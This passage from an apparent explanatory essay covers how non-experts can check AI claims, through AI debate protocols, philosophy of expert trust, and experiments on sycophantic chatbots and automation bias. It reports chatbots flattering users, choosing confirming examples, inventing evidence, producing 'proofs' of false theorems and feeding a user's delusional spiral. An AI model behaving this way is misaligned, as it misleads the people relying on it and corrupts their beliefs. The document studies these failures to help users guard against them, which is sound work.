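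Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if the debaters have enough computing power to check it, or if it would survive a few wrong steps. They add that an expert may be rightly confident of an answer but unable to argue for it in steps a layperson could verify, because the expert relies on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. The problem can arise even when no one is dishonest. If a chatbot produces a 100-page proof with one bad lemma, and a second chatbot can't find the error, the user is in the same position as Barnes and Christiano's judge.

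### Two replies and what they assume

In doubly-efficient debate, the method in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The second debater reads it and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

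One example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The first debater excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. The second debater objects, so the raters judge the study. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters, the first debater wins. This works only if small shifts in the raters' opinions don't add up to a large change in the final answer, the debaters predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements are right.

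The biggest drawback is that the AI must write out the full argument. The explainer *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI can become so long in human-checkable form that the AI could not feasibly write it out. Debates that explore only part of the argument avoid this requirement, but they bring back the obfuscation problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the debate short by changing what the second debater has to do. The protocol works as follows:

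1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. He does not have to find the flaw.
3. Alice picks a claim where she thinks Bob's figure is off and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a human can judge.

Alice earns points for correctly showing where Bob's probability estimates are wrong. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true while still saying that exactly one is false, and so the whole claim is too. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is then off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same tactic in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. She therefore no longer gains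 much by hiding a flaw from both herself and Bob.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two assumptions to ensure that an honest prover can win. The prover must know the answer to every smaller claim. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority finding still holds even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A mathematical proof is usually unstable because one false step can ruin it. When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects even correct ones to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for less precise ones.

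Their guarantee concerns the incentives of AI systems during training and covers averages over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that a judge will get any particular answer right. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build a good estimator, since its procedure requires access to the true answers. Someone checking a single claim can still apply the general idea of putting the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but they can't rely on the guarantee.

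The paper's history also shows how hard such arguments are to check. According to the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

### Choosing which expert to trust

When none of these methods applies, a non-expert has to decide whom to believe, a problem philosophers have long discussed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers a layperson, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim. B may be unable to do the research, assess the evidence or even understand it. Hardwig argues that B can still believe the claim rationally, and that B's beliefs would be cruder and less reliable if B insisted on thinking everything through alone. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics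 paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

In Hardwig's view, B's reasons are evidence only of A's competence, not of the claim itself. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* but agrees that experts depend on one another. For claims from an AI, Hardwig's point that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence seems more important. Brooks's friends trusted Brooks, who trusted ChatGPT, and nobody in that chain had any evidence. A certificate removes the need for the chain because it gives the user evidence for the claim itself.

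In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these provide weak evidence when the only endorsement of a claim comes from an AI.

Novices often can't assess an expert's arguments directly, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies can mislead, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. Chatbots have made such replies easy to produce. When Brooks's brother objected, ChatGPT supplied a long rebuttal, but this wasn't evidence for or against the theory. A debate between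 two AI systems is fairer, but it has the problems that Barnes and Christiano found.

A second endorsement adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones (both figures are invented). Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A second chatbot with the same rates and independent errors multiplies them by 3 again. If 1% of claims are true, one endorsement raises the probability to about 3%, and two raise it to about 8%. But if the second chatbot is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, its agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

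In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady still agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. Two runs of one chatbot probably fall between the independent pair and the guru's followers in how independent they are.

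Goldman's third source includes degrees, professional accreditation and ratings by other experts. The nearest equivalents for an AI are benchmark scores and published evaluations, which are useful but measure performance under test conditions. A model that scores well on short problems with known answers may do much worse after weeks of conversation with an enthusiastic user.

An outsider can assess interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot has no financial interest, but sycophancy has a similar effect, and the user doesn't need to know any physics to allow for it. Goldman is more worried about a bias that affects a whole field, because other experts will then confirm the error. Several chatbots that all learned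 to please their users would pose the same problem.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because novices can often check a prediction after the event. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A user can test a chatbot in the same way, by asking for many predictions or repairs and counting both the successes and the failures. The resulting record applies only to similar tasks and to the version of the model tested. A good record on repairing code is little evidence that a chatbot's new theory of gravity is right. Even a relevant record gives only a success rate, which can't show whether the latest claim is one of the failures.

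### Which claims have short certificates

What a non-expert can check therefore depends mainly on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What a non-expert can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, such as a timetable without clashes | Each condition, on the object itself | Whether a better one exists |
| Counterexample | The single case | Whether a weaker version of the claim is true |
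| Computation | A random test, if one exists, or a rerun | Whether it was the right computation |
| Formal proof | The verdict of a proof assistant | The statement match |
| Empirical generalisation | New observations | Cases that nobody has observed |
| Causal claim | The design and records of an experiment | Whether the records are accurate and the effect holds elsewhere |
| Novelty | The results of a literature search | Work that the search missed |
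| Importance | Whether specialists later use the result | Its value until then |

The first four kinds can have short certificates, though some are short only by a computer's standards. A formal proof can run to millions of lines, too many for a person to check by reading. Some computations have no known check that is faster than running them again.

The other four have no such certificates, but they can still have short refutations. A single paper from 1977 was enough to show that Kevin Barreto's solution to Erdős problem 333 was not new, but no number of searches could have proved that it was new.

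## Experiments on false confirmation by chatbots

An empirical generalisation has no certificate, so its support depends on which cases people examine and who picks them. Since 1960, psychologists have studied how people pick cases. In 2026, two psychologists repeated the best-known experiment with a chatbot picking the cases.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

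Six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Another 22 were wrong, most often announcing that the numbers go up by two, and one never announced a rule. The 22 had tried fewer than four sets of numbers on average, compared with eight for the six who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had never tried a set that broke the pattern they had in mind.

A student who thinks the rule is that the numbers go up by two might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit Wason's rule, as will any other set like them, because numbers that go up by two are always in increasing order. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help either, since both rules exclude it. The student can discover the mistake only by trying a set like 1, 2, 10, which breaks the student's rule but fits Wason's.

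Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Many later writers took this as evidence of a harmful "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the habit of testing cases one expects to fit is often sensible, and that whether it misleads depends on how the guess relates to the truth. For the guess "goes up by two", three of the possibilities are:

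| True rule | Compared with the guess | A set that exposes the error | Tests that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Wider | 1, 2, 10 | Only sets expected to fail |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1, 3, 5 or 4, 6, 2 | Either kind |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1, 3, 5 | Only sets expected to fit |

Wason had deliberately built his task on the first row. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which row applies, but they may know how common the thing they are predicting is. Imagine 1,000 stars, of which 100 have planets, and a theory that picks 100 stars as having planets and is correct for 60 of them. Checking a star that the theory picks exposes an error 40% of the time. Checking one of the other 900, which include the 40 missed stars with planets, exposes an error only about 4% of the time. Klayman and Ha show that checking the theory's picks is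 more likely to expose an error whenever the phenomenon is rare and the theory picks roughly the right number of cases.

The usual advice to "look for disconfirming evidence" can mean testing cases where the theory predicts "no" or testing the cases most likely to prove the theory wrong. Only the second is good advice in general.

Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues greatly improved people's success with a small change. The experimenters replaced the labels "fits" and "doesn't fit" with DAX for sets in increasing order and MED for all others. Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail, but they now had two rules to find, and looking for examples of both led them beyond their first guess.

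### When the chatbot picks the examples

Wason's students chose the sets themselves and he only marked them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens when a chatbot supplies the examples. They assumed a user with no confirmation bias at all, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The argument runs as follows:

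1. The user sees some data, forms a guess and tells the chatbot.
2. The chatbot produces an example that fits the guess, instead of one drawn from the world at random.
3. The user takes the example for a random draw from the world and becomes more confident in the guess.
4. The user repeats the guess, and the chatbot produces another example that fits it.

Suppose a narrow rule allows 10 triples, while the true rule allows 100, including those 10. The user considers the two rules equally likely and mentions the narrow one. A random draw would produce any given triple from the narrow rule with probability 1/10 if that rule were true, and 1/100 if the wider rule were true. Each example that fits the narrow rule therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 10, so three examples bring the odds to 1,000 to 1 and leave the user 99.9% confident in a false rule.

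The arithmetic is correct. If the examples were random draws and the wider rule were true, three in a row would all fit the narrow rule only once in 1,000 attempts. The error comes from the user's assumption that the examples were drawn at random. A chatbot that has heard the narrow rule will supply examples of it whichever rule is true, so the three triples, though genuine, give false confirmation and should leave the odds at 1 to 1.

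Batista and Griffiths also prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in the truth doesn't change. In the example, half the users mention the narrow rule and become 91% confident in it after a single example. The other half mention the wider rule and get examples drawn from all 100 triples. Nine in ten of them see an example that rules out the narrow rule, and the remaining tenth become 91% confident in the narrow rule. Everyone ends up more certain than before, but the average confidence in the true rule is still exactly 50%.

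### The experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths then recruited 557 people online to play a version of Wason's game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds they stated a rule and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be correct, and the chatbot gave them a new sequence between rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. The chatbot worked under different instructions in each of five groups:

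| Group | How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a list of even numbers prepared in advance | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on sequences, but plenty of praise | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

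Confidence moved the other way, rising between the first and third rounds by an average of 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 in the default group. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming group and 56.8 in the random group. Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they became far less sure of their wrong guesses. Someone attached to a theory might benefit more from that drop in confidence than from a slightly better chance of guessing right.

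The gap between the random and default groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the evidence for the other differences is weaker. The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly in how often they found the rule. The default group did worse than the disconfirming group, but the difference was barely significant, and only on a one-sided test.

Dropout is another concern, because 16.1% of participants in the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who quit may have been the most confused. Even if 16.1% of the random group also gave no final rule, and all of them would have got it wrong, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

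People did no worse with the agreeable chatbot than with the default one, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise. "Sycophancy" is therefore a slightly odd name for the effect, because a polite chatbot that illustrates whatever rule the user proposes would cause the same trouble. Disconfirming examples may have helped less than random ones because they can still fit another rule that is too narrow. For example, someone who thinks the numbers must go up by two and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "evenly spaced".

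Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task was abstract and had low stakes. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on it. The rule also suited their argument, because every example that fits an obvious guess like "consecutive even numbers" also fits the actual rule, "all even numbers", and so can't refute the guess. Other rules might have produced a smaller gap.

A much larger experiment points in the opposite direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot, which raised 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved choices away from the initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average and improved accuracy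 by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further the way they were leaning. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker moderating effect, but it still didn't make choices more extreme than having no conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. This could reconcile the two experiments. In the number game the chatbot contributed only examples, whereas in the decision tasks it could explain how to update a probability or mention a consideration the participant had missed. Asking about a standard statistical method is probably more like the decision tasks. Asking about a theory one has invented seems closer to the number game, unless the chatbot points out that the theory conflicts with known facts.

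### Why warnings and true facts are not enough

Allan Brooks suspected at times that ChatGPT was flattering him, and he carried on anyway. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a perfectly rational user would have done better. They simulated a user who starts undecided between two claims, one of them true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

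1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the true claim with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece.
4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot had picked the piece at random and reported it truthfully.

Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5, so the user passes 99% confidence in a claim once reports for it outnumber reports against it by 12. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% confident in the false claim within 100 rounds.

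With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of the simulated conversations end in a spiral. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot reports whatever evidence best supports the claim the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the conversations end in a spiral. The evidence then has no influence, and the outcome depends on which claim the user favoured early on. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic in one reply out of ten causes significantly more spirals than an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents evidence at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer, because its replies did not depend on the user's opinion.

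Forcing the chatbot to be truthful helps, since it then has to choose between two real pieces of evidence. But when the user states the false claim, a flattering chatbot can still report a piece that supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an impartial one. The model's numbers imply that if a chatbot always flatters but never lies, its reports favour the truth on average while the user's confidence in the false claim is below about 71%. Above that, they favour the false claim, and as her belief in it grows, reports supporting it become more likely.

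Warning the user also helps. In this version she knows that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often, so she estimates its sycophancy from its replies while weighing the claim. Spirals become much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, they still occur significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the flattery becomes obvious and she discounts nearly everything the chatbot says. Moderate flattery is harder to handle because some replies are honest and she can't tell which ones.

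Combining the two remedies doesn't remove the effect either. When the user has been warned, a flattering chatbot that states only facts does more harm than one that makes things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically than invention.

The simulation involved no human participants and used arbitrarily chosen numbers, so these rates are not forecasts. Chandra and colleagues present the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that seems right only within the conversation. The simulated user has no other source of evidence and cannot leave. A real user can also run a test that the chatbot didn't choose or ask a stranger. The simulations are a good reason to do that instead of trying to judge from the chatbot's replies how far to trust them.

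### How often chatbots agree with a wrong user

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely because researchers count different things. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, taken from SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The second figure is more relevant to someone checking a result.

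Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. An incorrect opinion lowered accuracy in every model. The wording "we think the answer is X" lowered accuracy the most, from 57% to 28%. Attributing the same wrong answer to an expert lowered it by 16 points. Whether users claimed to be experts themselves made almost no difference. Larger models adopted fewer wrong opinions but were no better at correcting their own mistakes.

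To test a model on theorems, researchers ask it to prove false statements. In *BrokenMath* (2025), GPT-5 was the best of ten models and still produced "proofs" of 29.0% of the false statements. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is out of date, but the method is still useful to non-experts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) takes results from recent papers, alters them to make them false, and gives them to a model with the prompt "Try to prove the following statement". The grader doesn't have to follow the mathematics, because any claimed proof must be wrong. *Euston* (2026) points out that if all the statements are false, a model that always answers "false" gets a perfect score. A fair test also includes true statements, and counts how often the model rejects those as well as how often it accepts false ones.

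*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the long personal conversations of 19 people who had been through a delusional spiral with a chatbot. Nine of the logs contained novel pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 stretches of such conversations to newer models and had another model grade each reply. Depending on the model, 9.9% to 37.6% of replies showed sycophantic behaviour, compared with 62.2% in the original conversations.

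That comparison makes the newer models look better than they are, because Moore and colleagues had picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the originals, its rate also fell, to 35.5%. It is fairer to compare models on the same replay, where behaviour that fed delusions appeared in about 32% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, 50% from the later GPT-4o and 16% from GPT-5.4. Models have improved, but a newer one isn't always safer. Adding another 100 messages of earlier conversation also raised GPT-5.4's rate by about four points.

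### What a user can change

The best-supported change is to have someone or something choose the test cases without reference to the hypothesis. A random number generator or a person who hasn't heard the hypothesis can do this. A fresh chatbot session may also work, if the user asks for a varied set of cases and doesn't say what they are for. The chatbot that checked the prime formula tested values in order. Five values picked at random from below 1,000 would have exposed the error more than nine times in ten.

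Batista and Griffiths tested random selection directly, but they imposed it on participants, so their experiment doesn't show whether people with a favourite theory would choose it themselves. Random cases also miss rare exceptions, and in the example of the stars, most would fall where the theory predicts nothing of interest. A sensible user would therefore add some cases where the theory makes its most surprising predictions.

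Users should also write down, before testing, what result would refute the claim. This step is part of eggsyntax's procedure, and it has less direct experimental support than random selection. The argument for it is mainly logical. A student asked to name a set of numbers that would prove "goes up by two" wrong would have had to consider sets that break the rule. A written commitment should also make it harder to restate a rejected rule in new words, as three of Wason's students did. The closest experimental test used the DAX and MED labels, which made people think about what lay outside their rule, but nobody in that experiment committed to anything in advance.

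The third change is to ask about the claim without revealing one's own view, which several experiments have tested. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 debatable questions as statements, beliefs and convictions, and tested all the versions on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plain questions drew almost no sycophancy, while the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher. The models agreed more when the user expressed more certainty. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had only a small effect.

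These results offer limited guidance for checking theorems because the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measured tone and agreement, not accuracy. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since a reply to an open question has no stated opinion to agree with.

Small changes in wording still affect how often recent models agree with a user, sometimes in unexpected directions. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on everyday choices such as naming a cat. Many newer models seemed to resist flattery, agreeing less often when the user added "right?" to the preferred option. But when the user wrote "I've settled on" a name and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. A hesitant "maybe?" also drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly all the models. Leaving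 out any hint of the preferred answer is safer than relying on a model to correct for it.

How helpful an answer feels is a poor guide to whether the wording worked. A study led by Cheng (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the model more. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found their extra-flattering chatbot less useful than the ordinary one.

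Asking for a proof also hints that the user believes the claim, because people don't usually ask for proofs of things they think are false. "Prove or disprove this" is more neutral. A stricter version, based on the matched pairs of true and false statements in *Euston*, is to ask for a proof of the claim in one new session and a proof of its opposite in another. If the model supplies both, its proofs of this kind of claim are worth very little. If it proves only one, the user has removed one source of error, but the model can still be wrong for other reasons. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, the models answered 43% of the questions incorrectly even when nobody had offered an opinion.

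## Experiments on deference to AI advice and on reading proofs

A model will sometimes give a wrong answer even to a neutral question, so it matters whether the user notices. Psychologists began studying this problem with autopilots and alarms, long before chatbots. They distinguish *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, from *errors of omission*, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A user who asks a chatbot to review a statistical analysis can make the first kind of error by running an unsuitable test that the chatbot recommends, and the second by not looking for a weakness that the chatbot left out.

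### Counting reversed judgments

The best-known reviews predate chatbots. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained over-reliance by the way people divide limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed computer aids for clinicians and proposed a way to measure errors of commission:

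1. A person answers without help.
2. The aid gives an answer that the experimenters know to be right or wrong.
3. The person answers again.
4. The experimenters count how often a correct first answer became wrong after wrong advice.

The first answer matters because someone who is wrong both times may not know the subject, whereas a change from a right answer to a wrong one suggests that the advice caused the error.

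*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in older medical studies gave up a correct judgment after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and it measures the same kind of rate among 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system that made substantial errors on about half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a DNA test. Specialists gave up a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%) and corrected a wrong judgment after good advice in 29.

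By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, because advice can improve an estimate without moving it across the 25% threshold. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may come from ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the two-week gap. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, the physician saw an answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and uses a language model to write its reply. The physician judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

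Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%.

That 35% can't be compared directly with the 7% in pathology because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. Dividing the dermatologists' 17 reversals by all 736 of their decisions gives only 2%. The 2% measures how much harm occurred with that particular mix of questions and answers. The 35% is a better guide to how someone is likely to react when a chatbot contradicts a correct belief.

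The 61 cases in which physicians ignored good advice also reduced their accuracy. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat ignoring good advice and following bad advice as opposite failures. They also distinguish the behavior of over-reliance from the feeling of trust. A user can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to save time.

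### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

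Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the gap there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

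The trial had no group without AI, and the comparison group had correct recommendations for the same three cases. Part of the gap could therefore come from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI. Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, which suggests that bad advice is worse than no advice.

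### Errors that lay readers miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 online workers on a task few of them would have done before. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the AI's answers by hand so that they could control the errors.

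| Error in the AI's figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions | 31% |

Workers had the definitions they needed at the bottom of every screen, but while they were good at matching a number against a table, they were poor at deciding whether it was the right kind of number. One table tested whether they would reject a correct figure from the AI. Recognizing that it was correct required understanding two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and just 21% of workers judged it correctly. These percentages rest on a handful of tables, but the pattern is worrying for anyone checking work in an unfamiliar field, because a chatbot's arithmetic slip is easier to catch than a well-executed calculation of the wrong quantity.

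The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment for a different finding. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, and they corrected fewer errors than the other workers. This is accurate, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra effort therefore made them accept more of the AI's figures, both correct and incorrect, without making them less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors.

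Bengio and colleagues also mention that workers with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the workers, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the workers would have done better without AI.

### Does expertise protect?

Dratsch and colleagues tested this by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment.

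| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then misrated more than half of the mammograms. Rosbach and colleagues also found that specialists with more years of practice moved less towards the AI's estimate. Their participants were more confident with AI support, and higher confidence in an aided estimate was associated with heavier reliance on the AI.

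Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) offer a more hopeful view in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which compares 13 studies of people interpreting data with help from an AI system. Nine of the studies found automation bias, and most of these tested either crowd workers or professionals on tasks unrelated to their jobs. The four that found no automation bias all tested professionals on tasks from their own work. Three studies did find some bias among professionals on realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker.

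The survey gives good reason not to assume that professionals at work behave like crowd workers paid by the task. It is much weaker evidence that knowledge protects people, because the professionals also had more motivation and more realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present case. The survey doesn't pool effect sizes, and it divides nine studies into subgroups of five, two and three, which total ten. The physicians in Pakistan and the dermatologists worked on questions from their own profession, and many of them still followed wrong advice.

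Those physicians were not treating real patients, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics, where researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, and a physician who accepts correct advice may write much the same note as one who reaches the same conclusion alone.

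### Telling a proof from a non-proof

A proof seems easier to check than a diagnosis, because the whole argument is on the page. In *Validations of proofs considered as texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) tested how well eight undergraduates, who were studying mathematics or training to teach it, could judge proofs. The students read four arguments, only one of which was a proof, for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n.

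At first the students judged correctly 46% of the time, about the same as chance. The theorem was that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, and one of the flawed arguments in effect proved the converse. An argument of this type assumes that n is a multiple of 3, writes it as 3m, and correctly finds that n² is 9m², which is a multiple of 3.

By the end of the interviews, after the students had reread the arguments, 81% of their judgments were correct, though nobody had taught them any new mathematics. Rereading probably helped, but an interviewer's repeated questions may also have hinted that something was wrong.

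Alcock and Weber (2005), in *Proof validation in real analysis*, looked at a subtler gap. Their 13 students read an argument that the sequence √1, √2, √3 and so on grows without bound. The argument inferred this from the fact that each term is larger than the one before. That inference is invalid, because the terms of 1 − 1/n (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on) also keep increasing but never reach 1. Six students rejected the argument, only two of them for a sound mathematical reason. Most of the students could see the problem once the interviewer directed them to the step. They knew enough to find the gap but had not asked what justified the move from one line to the next.

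Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features of the arguments. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reason one line followed from another. A reader can copy these eye movements but still needs knowledge of the subject to supply the missing reason.

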